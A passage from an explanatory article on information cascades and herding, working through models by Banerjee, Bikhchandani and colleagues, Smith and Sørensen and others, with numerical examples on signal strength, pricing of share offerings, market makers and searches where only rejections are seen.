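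Banerjee defends his payoffs as an approximation. With a large but finite number of options, it would be quite normal for only one to pay off, and his preliminary work on that case gave similar but much more complicated results. He also observes that real choices are often too coarse to reflect everything a person knows. Machines, for example, come in only a few sizes. He concedes that options close to the right one are often better than the rest and that his model leaves this out. The model therefore describes a search for one correct answer much better than it describes a decision about how much to invest.

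### What if the first person to be right earns more?

So far, everyone who picks the right option earns the same amount. Banerjee also considers a version in which the first person to pick it earns more, and everyone who picks it later earns the same smaller amount. He suggests academic research as an example, where being first matters a great deal but being third instead of second matters very little.

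The larger prize gives a person with a signal a reason to follow it, since she might be the first to be right. A person without a signal can still do no better than follow somebody else. The crowd behind an option can therefore keep growing, and each new member might have had a matching signal. Eventually the crowd is large enough that even people with signals of their own give up their chance of the larger prize and join it.

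The point at which this happens follows from the odds in Lemma 1. Suppose that m people in a row have picked the same option and that the next person's signal names a different one. Each of the m − 1 followers multiplies the odds in favour of the crowd's option by (1 − α + αβ)/(1 − α). The next person joins if the resulting odds are greater than the ratio of the larger prize to the smaller one. With α and β both at 0.5, each follower multiplies the odds by 1.5:

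| Larger prize divided by smaller prize | Size of crowd that a person with a different signal will join |
|---|---|
| 1 (the basic model) | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 100 | 13 |

In this example, a larger prize would change nothing unless it were at least 1.5 times the smaller one. Even a hundredfold difference only delays the herd, because the evidence from the crowd grows exponentially with the crowd's size. The delay is still useful because, while it lasts, people who have signals act on them, and one of these people may find the right option.

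Banerjee accepts that high enough rewards for originality could eliminate herding, and he expects the objection that society would introduce such rewards, perhaps including patents, wherever herding did enough harm. He replies that it is hard to imagine such a reward for diners choosing a restaurant, and that the protection patents give seems to vary a lot from case to case. Science has a similar arrangement, the "priority rule", which gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens had argued in earlier work that this rule spreads scientists across research programmes in close to the best way for society, but in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) he examines how it might fall short.

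The reward could also depend on how many people have already picked an option. Banerjee finds that everyone picks the same option if the reward rises steeply with that number. He expects a reward that falls with the number to discourage herding, but *Herding driven by the desire to differ* (Heinsalu, 2019) shows that it can do the opposite. Its model has two actions and both strong and weak signals, and people lose something by doing what earlier people did. Bob will therefore follow Ann only if his own evidence supports her choice. Carol then learns more from seeing him follow Ann than she would without that loss, and this can be enough to make her ignore a strong signal she would otherwise have followed.

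## Which conditions make herding certain, and which prevent it?

Bikhchandani and colleagues prove in their 1992 article that cascades arise under much wider conditions than the basic model's two states, two signals and two actions. In their general model, the option can have any finite number of possible values, some above the cost and some below it, and people still choose between adopting and rejecting. They show in Proposition 1 that the probability that a cascade has started approaches 1 as the line grows longer, provided that three conditions hold.

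The first condition is that there are finitely many possible signals, each of which can occur whatever the true value is, so no signal is conclusive. The second is that the signals have *ordered likelihood ratios*, meaning that a higher signal becomes more likely, relative to a lower one, as the true value rises. A higher signal therefore always raises a person's estimate of the value. The third condition, "no long-run ties", is that no possible value exactly equals the cost.

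### Why a cascade has to start

The proof begins by assuming that no cascade has started, however many people have chosen. Each person's action must then have depended on her signal. Because the signals are ordered, she adopts if her signal is above some cutoff and rejects if it is below, so later people can infer from her action which side of the cutoff her signal fell on. With three possible signals, for example, there are only two possible cutoffs, so in a long enough line people must use at least one of them repeatedly.

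Each decision made with the same cutoff is like another toss of a coin whose bias depends on the true value, so by the law of large numbers, someone far down the line could infer the true value almost with certainty. Her own signal would then barely change her belief. If the signal accuracy is 0.7 and the social belief has reached 0.99, an L signal lowers her belief only to 0.977, and she adopts anyway. She is therefore in a cascade, which contradicts the assumption that none would start.

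According to this argument, a cascade must start by the time people are nearly certain. But Bikhchandani and colleagues note that it will often start much earlier and be wrong, as happens in the basic model when two people adopt a bad option.

The condition on ties matters because people can be nearly certain of an option's value and still not know whether to adopt it. Suppose the option may be worth 0, 1/2 or 1, costs 1/2, and is in fact worth 1/2. People's estimates approach 1/2, so even a weak signal can determine whether someone adopts. A cascade may then never start, though nobody is worse off, since adopting and rejecting are equally good.

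### Does a wider choice of actions help?

In 1993 the economist In-Ho Lee studied choices with more options than adopting or rejecting. According to the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, he showed that wrong cascades still arise whenever the options are separate points, and that they can also arise when the options form several separate intervals.

Cascades disappear if people can fine-tune their actions and have a reason to do so. Banerjee's all-or-nothing prize gives them no such reason. Suppose instead that the true value is 0 or 1, and each person picks any number between them and loses the square of the distance between her number and the true value. Her best choice is the probability she assigns to the value being 1, so every signal changes her action. Kartik, Lee and colleagues show in *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (2021) that people then eventually learn the truth from any informative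 signals.

One might expect each additional option to bring people closer to this result. The survey tests the idea by offering people M evenly spaced options from 0 to 1, with the same penalty. Each person picks the option closest to her belief, and follows her own signal if two are equally close. For a signal accuracy of 0.7, working through the choices gives these results:

| Options available | Net count at which a cascade starts | Average squared error in the end |
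|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 2 | 0.155 |
| 0, 1/2, 1 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 3 | 0.073 |
| 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1 | 4 | 0.033 |

Adding a third option, 1/2, makes the outcome worse. Ann's belief is 0.7 after an H and 0.3 after an L, and both are closer to 1/2 than to 0 or 1. She therefore picks 1/2 whatever she draws, so her choice reveals nothing, and everyone after her does the same. The middle option lowers Ann's expected loss from 0.3 to 0.25, but later people no longer learn her signal, as they would if she had to choose 0 or 1. With five options, her two signals lead to different choices again, and people keep revealing their signals for longer than they would with two options.

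Even a fine scale may not help if signals are weak. When signals have an accuracy of 0.51, people do no better with 49 options than with three. With 49 options, the ones nearest the middle are about 0.479, 0.5 and 0.521. Ann's belief is either 0.49 or 0.51, so she still picks 0.5. The error shrinks to zero as the number of options grows without limit, but not steadily.

### What if some signals are very strong?

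Proposition 1 requires a finite number of possible signals, which matters because it limits their strength. If none of them is conclusive, one must be the strongest, and enough contrary evidence will outweigh it. Signals with such a limit are *bounded*. They are *unbounded* if, however confident a person is, there is some chance of a signal strong enough to change her mind. The distinction depends on the beliefs that signals justify, so a signal that can be any number between 0 and 1 may be bounded or unbounded.

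Smith and Sørensen (2000) showed that, with two states, a finite set of actions and shared tastes, whether people eventually learn the truth depends on whether their signals are bounded. A wrong herd can last forever if signals are bounded, but if they are unbounded, the social belief converges to the truth and, from some point on, everyone chooses correctly.

The social belief is a *martingale*, which means that a rational person cannot expect the next action to raise or lower it. If she did, she should have changed her belief already. A martingale that stays between fixed limits, as a probability does, must settle down, and the belief can settle only where further actions reveal nothing new. With unbounded signals, this happens only at certainty, because at any other belief some signals would still lead a person to adopt and others to reject. A rational belief of 99.9 percent is wrong only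 one time in a thousand, and the chance of error falls to zero as the belief approaches certainty, so the certainty must also be correct.

### A worked case of an unbounded signal

Ohio State University lecture notes on Smith and Sørensen include an example that can be worked out exactly. Each person receives a signal s between 0 and 1, which equals the probability that the option is good, judged from that signal alone. The signal's probability density is 2s if the option is good and 2(1 − s) if it is bad, so high signals are more common when the option is good. The option is equally likely to be good or bad at the start, and adopting it costs 1/2.

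Ann adopts if her signal is above 1/2, which has probability 3/4 if the option is good and 1/4 if it is bad. Her adoption makes the odds 3 to 1 that the option is good. Bob follows her unless his signal is below 1/4. If he adopts, the odds rise to 5 to 1. If he rejects, they fall to 3 to 7. All down the line, each adoption adds 2 to the odds that the option is good, and each rejection adds 2 to the odds that it is bad.

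After ten adoptions in a row, the odds that the option is good are 21 to 1, a social belief of 0.955. The eleventh person rejects only if her signal is below 1/22, which happens about 9 percent of the time if the option is bad and 0.2 percent if it is good. If she does reject, her decision outweighs the ten adoptions and the social belief drops to 0.328, because people know that only a very strong signal could have made her do it.

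That is how the crowd escapes from its mistakes. If the option is bad, the probability that the first n people all adopt it is

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{5}{6}\cdots\frac{2n-1}{2n}\right)^2 \approx \frac{1}{\pi n}.$$

This comes to 3.1 percent for ten people and 0.3 percent for 100, and it approaches zero as the line gets longer. If the option is good, the probability that every person adopts, from Ann onwards, is

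$$\frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{15}{16}\cdot\frac{35}{36}\cdots = \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 0.637.$$

More often than not, an endless line of people all adopt a good option. They form a herd, but none of them is ever in a cascade, because each would have rejected the option on a low enough signal.

### Why herds form even without cascades

Smith and Sørensen found that when people share the same tastes, a herd forms with probability 1 whether signals are bounded or unbounded. Someone who breaks a run of adoptions must think, given everything she knows, including the earlier actions, that the option is more likely bad than good. Later people can infer this, so the social belief falls below 1/2. The social belief must eventually settle, but it would keep jumping back and forth across 1/2 if such reversals continued forever, so the reversals must stop.

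A herd without a cascade can also be wrong. In a second example from the lecture notes on Smith and Sørensen, signals again take a continuous range of values, but the belief that a signal justifies on its own always lies between 2/5 and 2/3. If the cost is again 1/2, a run of adoptions raises the social belief to 0.571, 0.593, 0.598 and so on, approaching but never reaching 0.6, where a cascade would begin. Each adoption is less surprising than the last, so it adds less to the belief. The probability that someone breaks the run falls so fast that the run may never end. If the option is bad, the probability that everyone ends up adopting it is 1/2.

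A single rejection late in this run would return the social belief almost to 1/2. Smith and Sørensen call the result of such a run a *limit cascade*, which is nearly as fragile as an ordinary cascade. The lecture notes also consider a few people who always choose the same action, whatever they know. Others then attribute a surprising rejection to one of them, so the social belief moves less, but learning still stops at the same points.

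In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues regard the choice between bounded and unbounded signals as largely a matter of convenience, because no data could distinguish strong signals that are extremely rare from ones that never occur. They also observe that much real information comes in only a few grades, such as a friend's "yeah" when asked whether a film is worth seeing, which favours true cascades. If private signals cost even a little to acquire, people eventually stop acquiring them, so learning stops even when signals are unbounded.

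Strong signals also affect whether people benefit from seeing one another's choices. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (Noguchi, Sato and colleagues, 2026) studies groups in which most signals are ordinary but some are conclusive, meaning they reveal the truth. The first few people choose without seeing anyone else, and everyone after them sees all earlier choices. If conclusive signals are rare, the last person does best when all the others choose independently, because each action then reveals a signal. As conclusive signals become more common, it becomes better for more people to see earlier choices, because someone who goes against an established run shows that her signal was conclusive. Without a run, nobody could tell.

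### What if people want different things?

The models so far assume that everyone agrees on the best action in each state. When tastes differ, learning can also fail in another way, which Smith and Sørensen call *confounded learning*. People keep using their own signals, but the mixture of their actions no longer reveals anything about the state.

The lecture notes illustrate it with drivers in Texas who choose between a high road and a low road. Some are going to Houston and some to Dallas, and nobody can see where the others are headed. In one state of the world, the high road is right for Houston and the low road for Dallas, and in the other state it is the reverse. If 70 percent of drivers are going to Houston, then once the existing drivers know the state, the busier road is the one to Houston, so a newcomer can easily tell which road is which.

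Before that, however, learning can get stuck. Take the bounded signals from the previous example, and suppose that for Dallas drivers, being on the right road matters twice as much in the first state as in the second. For Houston drivers, it matters equally in both. When the social belief in the first state is 0.375, the drivers behave as follows:

| State | Houston drivers on the low road | Dallas drivers on the low road | All drivers on the low road |
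|---|---|---|---|
| High road is right for Houston | 90% | 70% | 84% |
| Low road is right for Houston | 94.5% | 59.5% | 84% |

Drivers of both kinds respond to their signals, but in opposite directions, so the two effects cancel and 84 percent take the low road in either state. Each new driver therefore learns nothing from the traffic and has to rely on her own signal, so the split continues forever.

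Confounded learning does not require a rare coincidence, because a belief that starts close enough to the confounding point has a positive probability of converging to it. It does require at least two groups with opposed preferences. If there are more than two actions and signals are unbounded, it occurs only in exceptional cases. The other possible outcome is that each group forms its own herd, with all the Houston drivers on one road and all the Dallas drivers on the other.

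### What if there are more than two states?

Unbounded signals are enough for learning when there are two states. With three or more, the corresponding condition is much harder to meet, because a signal must be able to make a person almost certain of any one of the states. Kartik and colleagues show that even normally distributed signals, a standard assumption in statistics, do not meet this condition.

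In their example, the state is 1, 2 or 3, and each person's signal is the state plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1.2. A very high signal is strong evidence for state 3, and a very low one is strong evidence for state 1. No signal is strong evidence for state 2, because a signal near 2 could easily come from state 1 or 3. People start with probabilities of 0.35, 0.10 and 0.55 for the three states. No signal can raise the first person's belief in state 2 above about 14 percent.

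Even so, people may learn the truth if it is state 2. They choose among three actions, each of which is best in one state. The first person wrongly picks action 1 or action 3. If she picks action 1, someone after her eventually draws a signal high enough to convince him that action 1 is wrong, and he picks action 3 instead. Later, another person draws a low signal and picks action 1. After enough of these reversals, people conclude that the truth is probably in between and settle on action 2.

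Kartik and colleagues call the condition behind this result *excludability*. It requires that, in any state where one action is better than another, a person could draw a signal that makes her almost certain it is better. This must hold whatever she believed before, unless she had already ruled that state out. If the condition holds, people learn to choose correctly from any set of actions. If it fails and the number of states is finite, they may not learn to do so for some set of actions. People can therefore learn which action is right even if nobody can identify it directly, as long as somebody can always rule out a wrong one.

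Excludability depends on people's preferences as well as their signals. Suppose that, with the same signals and starting beliefs, people can only accept or decline a bet that costs 1/2 and pays 1 if the state is exactly 2. Nobody's belief in state 2 can exceed 14 percent, so everyone declines, even if the state is 2. The problem is that declining is better both above and below state 2. Kartik and colleagues show that normal signals are sufficient if preferences have *single-crossing differences*, meaning that as the state rises, the preference between any two actions reverses at most once. A person then only needs evidence that the state is high enough or low enough, which normal signals can provide.

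Their result still holds if, for example, each person sees only the previous person's action. Learning would fail if infinitely many people each had some fixed chance of seeing nobody beyond, say, the first ten.

### How slow is successful learning?

Even when people eventually choose correctly, getting there may take a very long time. Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning*, measured progress by the log-odds of the true state under the social belief. These log-odds would grow in proportion to the number of people if everyone could see earlier signals, but they always grow more slowly when people see only earlier actions. The size of the slowdown depends on how often very strong signals occur.

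For normally distributed signals centred on +1 in one state and −1 in the other, with standard deviation σ, it grows approximately as

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\log t}.$$

If σ is 2, a single signal points to the right state about 69 percent of the time. After a million people have acted, the social belief corresponds to odds of only a few hundred to one, which about 11 visible signals would produce on average. Doubling the logarithm of those odds would take about 10²⁴ people.

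The reason is that the more certain the social belief, the stronger the signal needed to overturn it, and the less anyone learns from seeing one more person conform. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues show that reversals are few whatever the signal distribution, so a long delay before the last mistake must come from a long run of wrong choices. With normally distributed signals, such runs are common enough that the expected time until the last mistake is infinite. When very strong signals are less rare, the expected time can be finite.

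Every crowd can eventually get it right even when the expected time to do so is infinite, as the worked case of an unbounded signal shows. In that case, the probability that the first n people all choose wrongly is about 1/(πn). The expected length of this wrong run is the sum of these probabilities, 1/π + 1/(2π) + 1/(3π) and so on, which grows without limit. Most wrong runs are short, but the rare long ones are long enough to make the average infinite.

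Rosenberg and Vieille (2019), in *On the Efficiency of Social Learning*, found a simple test for when this happens. They call learning efficient if the expected total number of wrong choices is finite. Let F(x) be the probability, before the state is known, that a person's own signal gives the option a chance of at most x of being good. If signals are symmetric between the two states, learning is efficient exactly when

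$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{F(x)}\,dx < \infty.$$

In the worked case, F(x) = x, so the integral is infinite and learning is inefficient. Learning is also inefficient with normal signals, because extreme beliefs are even rarer. Rosenberg and Vieille also found that seeing the entire history instead of just the previous choice does not change whether learning is efficient.

They left open whether showing people something else could help. Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, answer the question for signals where F(x) behaves like x^α when x is small. Without intervention, learning is efficient if α is below 1. If α is 1 or more, learning is inefficient, and even a planner who sees all past actions and chooses what to reveal about them to each person cannot make it efficient. If the planner reveals precise information, people ignore their own signals, so their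 actions reveal little. If the information is vague, people make more mistakes.

The planner could also offer a payment for going against the crowd. Brandl and colleagues prove that, to make learning efficient, the planner would have to keep offering close to the full value of a correct choice to infinitely many people. The offers would add up to an infinite amount, but the total the planner expects to pay can be as small as one likes. This is because the offers apply only when the social belief is already extreme, and few people then have a signal strong enough to make them accept. The offers improve learning by making conformity more informative, since people can infer that someone who turned down the payment did not have strong contrary evidence.

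### What if people can wait?

All these results assume a fixed order. If people can choose when to act, each has a reason to let others go first, and delay becomes evidence. Suppose everyone with an H signal invested immediately. Anyone who waited a moment could count the investors and learn the state, so waiting would be better. But if they all waited, nobody would learn anything by waiting, so investing immediately would be better.

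Chamley and Gale resolved this tension in a 1994 model, which Bikhchandani and colleagues describe in their survey. Only some people have an opportunity to invest, and more of them do when conditions are good. People with an opportunity therefore have some reason for optimism, but they don't know how many others can invest. In equilibrium, they invest or wait at random, with probabilities that make the two options equally attractive. If few invest at first, those who waited infer that few had the opportunity and that conditions are probably bad. Investment may then stop, even if conditions are good.

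Waiting can also end in a rush. In a 1997 model by Zhang, people know how accurate their own signals are but not how accurate other people's are. Those with better signals gain less from waiting, so the best-informed person acts first. Everyone else immediately copies her, so the whole crowd relies on one signal. The choice of timing changes the outcome less in an equilibrium that Wang described in 2017, where patient people act one at a time, much as in the basic model, until those left either all invest or all wait forever.

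### The conditions compared

In this table, learning succeeds if people's choices eventually become as good as they would be if everyone knew the state.

| Condition | Effect on cascades | Effect on eventual learning |
|---|---|---|
| Two actions, finitely many ordered signals, none conclusive, no long-run ties | One starts with probability 1 | Can fail |
| The true value exactly equals the cost | One may never start | Nothing to lose, since both actions are equally good |
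| A few more options | They still occur, sometimes sooner | Can fail, and may get worse before it gets better |
| Continuous options, with a best action that shifts with every change of belief | None before people are certain | Succeeds |
| Bounded signals with a continuous range of values | May not occur, but a herd still forms | Can fail |
| Unbounded signals, two states, shared tastes | None, but a herd still forms | Succeeds, often very slowly |
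| Opposed tastes | May not occur, even when actions stop being informative | Can fail |
| Three or more states | Depend on both signals and preferences | Succeeds if some signal can rule out any wrong action |
| Freedom to wait | People may all wait, or all rush to follow the first to act | Can fail |

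## What decides whether people herd on adopting or on rejecting?

In the basic model, the cost of adopting equals the option's expected value before anyone acts, so cascades of adoption and rejection start equally easily. A higher cost makes rejection cascades start more easily, and a lower cost does the same for adoption cascades.

### How the cost tilts the outcome

Suppose each signal is correct with probability 0.7 and adopting costs 0.6. Ann adopts if she draws an H, which raises her belief to 0.7, and rejects if she draws an L. If she rejects, Bob rejects whatever he draws, because even an H only cancels Ann's L and leaves his belief at 0.5, which is below the cost. A single rejection therefore starts a down cascade.

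An up cascade starts only when the net count reaches 2. If Ann adopts and Bob draws an L, his belief is again 0.5, so he rejects and the count returns to 0. If he draws an H, he adopts and the count rises to 2. Carol's belief would then be 0.7 even with an L, so she adopts whatever she draws. At a cost of 0.4, by contrast, one adoption starts an up cascade, while a down cascade needs two rejections. The same was true at a cost of 1/2 when indifferent people always adopted.

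Let X be the probability that a good option ends in an up cascade when the cost is 0.6. Ann must adopt, which happens with probability p. Bob then either adopts, with probability p, and the cascade begins, or he rejects and the process starts again. So

$$X = p\,[\,p + (1-p)X\,], \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad X = \frac{p^2}{1-p(1-p)}.$$

With p = 0.7 this is 0.49/0.79, or 0.62. For a bad option, p and 1 − p change places and the result is 0.09/0.79, or 0.11. The same reasoning covers every other cost, apart from the exact boundaries, where people can be indifferent:

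| Cost | Lead that starts an up cascade | Lead that starts a down cascade | Chance of an up cascade, good option | Chance of an up cascade, bad option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | none needed | impossible | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 1 adoption | 2 rejections | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 2 adoptions | 1 rejection | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Above 0.7 | impossible | none needed | 0 | 0 |

Raising the cost from 0.49 to 0.51 cuts a good option's chance of success from 0.89 to 0.62, but raising it further to 0.69 doesn't change what people do.

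The direction of the herd depends on the cost relative to the starting belief. A person adopts when the odds that the option is good are above C/(1 − C). If the option starts with a 40 percent chance of being good and costs 0.5, the evidence must multiply the odds by more than 1.5 before anyone adopts. The same is true of a 50 percent chance and a cost of 0.6, so people behave identically in the two cases. In Banerjee's restaurant example, the starting odds were 51 to 49 in favor of A, so one diner choosing A could lead everyone else to choose it, whereas a herd on B would have needed a lead of two diners.

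### Missed opportunities and bad investments

In a wrong down cascade, each person who rejects the good option forgoes a gain of 1 − C. In a wrong up cascade, each person pays C for something worthless. At a cost of 0.6, the crowd rejects a good option with probability 0.38 and adopts a bad one with probability 0.11. At a cost of 0.4, these probabilities are reversed. Within this range, the cost therefore changes which mistake is more likely, but the average error rate stays at 0.247, the same as with a cost of 1/2 and a coin toss.

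When investing costs 0.6, missed opportunities do more damage overall than bad investments. A missed opportunity forgoes a gain of only 0.4, while a bad investment loses 0.6, but missed opportunities are more than three times as likely. A person late in the line loses an average of 0.076 to missed opportunities and 0.034 to bad investments, across good and bad options. The basic model doesn't let people see how earlier choices turned out. If they could, missed opportunities would still be harder to discover, because adopters of a bad option learn that it is bad, but an option that everyone rejects produces no results.

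A higher adoption cost also makes popularity better evidence of quality. When adopting costs 0.6, an up cascade starts only at a net count of 2, so an option that everyone adopts is good with probability 0.845. When it costs 0.4, an up cascade starts at a net count of 1, and the probability is only 0.7.

### Why a seller may prefer a low price

The cost of adopting is often a price that a seller chooses, and the seller knows that a few early refusals could put off everyone else. Welch studied this problem for companies selling shares to the public for the first time. As Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their survey, US law requires such a company to offer all its shares at one price, so it can't lower the price if early investors refuse.

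Suppose the seller knows no more than the buyers do about what the shares are worth, and that indifferent people buy. Only three prices are worth considering. At 1 − p, even a person with an L buys, so everyone does. At 1/2, one purchase starts an up cascade and a lead of two refusals starts a down cascade. At p, an up cascade needs a lead of two purchases and a single refusal can end all sales. Any price in between would lower the revenue from each sale without attracting more buyers. For a very long line of potential buyers, the average revenue per person is as follows:

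| Signal accuracy | Price of 1 − p | Price of 1/2 | Price of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.329 | 0.205 |
| 0.7 | 0.300 | 0.316 | 0.257 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.275 | 0.405 |

When signals are weak, the seller earns the most with the low price because a small discount removes a large risk. With a signal accuracy of 0.55, cutting the price from 0.5 to 0.45 reduces the revenue from each sale by a tenth but removes a one-in-three chance that a down cascade stops sales.

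Cong and Xiao prove that 1 − p is the best price if production is free and signal accuracy is at most about 0.59. The accuracy limit is sufficient but not necessary, since in a very long line 1 − p stays best up to an accuracy of about 0.68. They add in a footnote that the best price is otherwise either 1 − p or 1/2. That cannot be right for very accurate signals, because at an accuracy of 0.9 a price of p earns much more than either.

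New shares do sell for less than they are worth in many countries, as Bikhchandani and colleagues note, but this alone doesn't show that fear of a down cascade is the reason. Welch also predicts that companies with favourable inside information may risk setting a price so high that the offering sometimes fails. According to the survey, they do this to set themselves apart from companies with worse prospects, for which a high price is riskier.

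Welch also predicts that the underwriter, the bank that sells the shares, may want to spread its sales effort over separate groups so that investors don't learn about one another's decisions. The model shows how this could raise revenue. If signals are 70 percent accurate and no investor sees what any other does, everyone with an H will pay 0.7. On average, half of investors have an H, so the seller earns 0.35 per person, more than it could earn at any single price if investors could watch one another.

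A seller can also limit the damage by changing the price after each customer. With an accuracy of 0.7, the seller might first ask Ann for 0.7. She pays only if she has an H, so her decision reveals her signal, and the expected revenue is 0.35, more than the 0.3 the seller would get by setting a price she would pay with either signal. If she buys, Bob will pay 0.5 with an L or 0.845 with an H. He has an H with probability 0.58, so asking for 0.845 brings in 0.49 on average, slightly less than the certain 0.5. A seller interested only in the next sale would therefore ask for 0.5 and learn nothing from Bob, but a patient seller might accept the small loss to learn his signal, since good news would allow higher prices later. In a 2008 model by Bose and colleagues, which Bikhchandani and colleagues describe, the seller eventually settles on a price low enough to start a buying cascade. This takes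 longer on average when the seller is more patient, and with nearly perfect patience the revenue per buyer approaches the option's full average value of 1/2.

Production costs can rule out a low price altogether. Cong and Xiao point out that if each unit costs more than p to produce, any price that covers the cost is too high for Ann, even if she has an H. She refuses and so does everyone else, however good the product is. (A later section explains how requiring a minimum number of supporters can get around this, and why it makes cascades run mainly toward adoption.)

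### Why a moving market price can prevent cascades

In a competitive market, the price rises when people buy and falls when they sell. *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) shows that this price adjustment prevents herding when traders are uncertain only about how an event has affected an asset's value.

In a simple example, a share is equally likely to turn out to be worth 1 or 0. Dealers called market makers quote an "ask" price at which they will sell the share and a "bid" price at which they will buy it. Competition drives them to prices at which they break even on average. Half of the traders have a signal about the share's value that is correct with probability 0.7. The other half are "noise traders", who buy, sell or do nothing with equal probability, whatever the share is worth. A purchase is some evidence that the share is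 worth 1, so the market makers ask 0.62, the probability that it is worth 1 given that somebody wants to buy. By the same logic, they bid 0.38.

Ann draws an H, values the share at 0.7 and buys it. Her purchase raises the social belief to 0.62, and the market makers raise their ask price to 0.73 and their bid price to 0.50. If Bob now draws an L, he values the share at 0.41, so he sells. The price already reflects what earlier purchases revealed, however many there were, so his own signal still determines whether the share looks cheap or expensive to him.

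Bikhchandani and colleagues' survey gives a short proof by contradiction that no cascade can begin in such a market. If one did, trades would reveal nothing, so market makers would set both prices equal to the social belief. But a trader with an H would value the share above that price and buy, while a trader with an L would value it below that price and sell. Their actions would then depend on their signals, which cannot happen in a cascade. Trades therefore keep revealing information, and the price converges to the share's true value.

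This result depends on the noise traders. Without them, market makers would lose money on average to better-informed traders, so they would set prices at which nobody wanted to trade. Everyone would then refrain from trading whatever their signals, which is also a cascade.

Herding can return when traders are uncertain about more than one thing. Avery and Zemsky consider a market where traders don't know whether anything has happened to change an asset's value or, if so, whether the value rose or fell. Some traders then follow the trend, buying after a price rise although they would have sold at the start. This need not make the price wrong, because prices already reflect that trades reveal less during such a run. But Avery and Zemsky find that if traders are also unsure how well informed the others are, herding can briefly push the price far from the asset's value. Herding as they define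 it differs from an information cascade, since a trader who follows the trend may still be responding to her signal.

True cascades can return if trading is costly. At a price of 0.99, an H with an accuracy of 0.7 raises a trader's estimate by only about 0.006, and an L lowers it by about 0.013. If each trade costs 0.02, neither signal is worth acting on, so informed people stop trading. The survey attributes this result to a 2007 model by Romano. It also describes work by Cipriani and Guarino on assets that are worth more to some people than to others, such as shares that bring control of a private company. In their model, people who value the asset highly buy and the rest sell, whatever their signals, and the cascade can be wrong. In a 2004 model by Chari and Kehoe, people choose when to trade. Those still waiting for a signal eventually decide that further information isn't worth the delay,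 and all buy or all sell together.

### What if nobody can see refusals?

Anyone can find out how many cars of a certain model have been sold, but not how many people considered buying one and decided against it. Guarino, Harmgart and Huck (2011) model this kind of situation in *Aggregate information cascades*. People choose in a random order without knowing their own place in it, and each sees only the total number of adoptions so far. In equilibrium, only cascades of adoption can arise.

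If people who saw no adoptions always rejected, whatever their signals, the first person would reject, and so would everyone after her. People would then learn nothing about the option from a total of zero, so a person with an H signal should adopt, which contradicts the assumption.

In a group of three, someone who sees no adoptions may be first in line, second after one refusal or third after two. If signals have an accuracy of 0.7 and the others follow theirs, the probability of seeing no adoptions is (1 + 0.3 + 0.09)/3 for a good option and (1 + 0.7 + 0.49)/3 for a bad one. The social belief is therefore 0.39, and an H raises it to 0.60, above the cost of 1/2, so she adopts. In larger groups, seeing no adoptions lowers the social belief further, but it always stays above 0.3, the level that a single L would justify, so an H is always enough to bring it back above 1/2. Cavatorta, Guarino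 and Huck prove in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information* that a person who sees no adoptions should follow her signal whatever strategy other people use.

The number of adoptions needed to start an up cascade depends on the size of the group. At the same accuracy and cost, Cavatorta and colleagues put it at two adoptions in a group of 3, four in a group of 10 and seven in a group of 19. Four adoptions are weaker evidence that the option is good in a group of 19 than in a group of 10, because more people may have refused without being seen. In the two larger groups, the model predicts that people will adopt almost 60 percent of the time, although only half of all options are good. In a very large population, according to Bikhchandani and colleagues, an up cascade is certain even if the option is bad.

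The result depends on people not knowing how many others have had the chance to adopt. In *Biased Social Learning* (Herrera and Hörner, 2012), people arrive at random times but at a known average rate, and they see when each earlier investment took place. The longer nobody invests, the more likely that several people have come and gone without investing. The social belief therefore falls gradually while nobody invests and jumps up with each investment. If signals are bounded, the belief can fall so low that even the strongest favourable signal would not persuade anyone to invest. A down cascade is therefore possible even though nobody has seen a refusal.

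### When the first acceptance ends the search

A search that stops at the first acceptance has the opposite bias, because only rejections can cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a paper sent from journal to journal. Another example is a donated kidney that doctors offer to one patient after another until somebody takes it.

Suppose referees' signals have an accuracy of 0.7 and half of all papers are good. If referees accept a paper only when they think it has more than a 60 percent chance of being good, one rejection keeps it from ever being published. A good paper's chance of publication is then 0.7 and a bad one's is 0.3. If they require only a 40 percent chance, it takes two rejections, and the chances of publication rise to 0.91 and 0.51.

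If referees instead judged each paper only on their own signals, almost any paper would eventually get published. After submission to ten journals, a good paper would be practically certain of acceptance, but a bad one would also have a 97 percent chance. Knowing about earlier rejections therefore leads referees to turn down some good papers, along with many bad ones that would otherwise get published.

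Referees may not know where else a paper has been submitted, but Herrera and Hörner observe that they would still wonder whether it had been rejected. They compare cases where people can see earlier refusals with cases where people can only infer them from the time that has passed. In one of their examples, the option is equally likely to be good or bad, investing costs 1/2, and the strongest favourable signal implies a 0.73 probability that the option is good. When refusals are visible, the probability that nobody ever invests is about 16 percent for a good option and 44 percent for a bad one. When refusals are hidden, these probabilities fall to 14 and 39 percent.

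Hiding refusals therefore saves some good options from being abandoned in this example, but it lowers the average gain from the search from 0.070 to 0.061. An option that nobody ever takes up has only a 27 percent chance of being good, whether or not refusals are visible, so giving up is usually right, and people give up less often when refusals are hidden.

The effect of hiding refusals depends on a property of the signals called the *hazard ratio*. Some investors have signals that only just reach the cutoff for investing. The hazard ratio is their share of all investors when the option is good, divided by their share when it is bad. If the ratio rises with the cutoff, as it does in the example, hiding refusals makes investment more likely and lowers the average gain. If the ratio falls as the cutoff rises, both effects reverse.

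## Why do rational people follow others into error?

A person in a cascade follows others because this improves her own chance of being right. But following also hides her signal from everyone behind her, a harm Banerjee calls the herd externality. The basic model, in which adopting costs 1/2 and indifferent people toss a coin, is simple enough that we can calculate the size of this harm.

Suppose each signal is correct with probability 0.7, Ann and Bob have both adopted, and it is Carol's turn. She will be right with probability 0.753 if she follows them and 0.7 if she relies on her own signal. She cares only about her own payoff, so she follows them.
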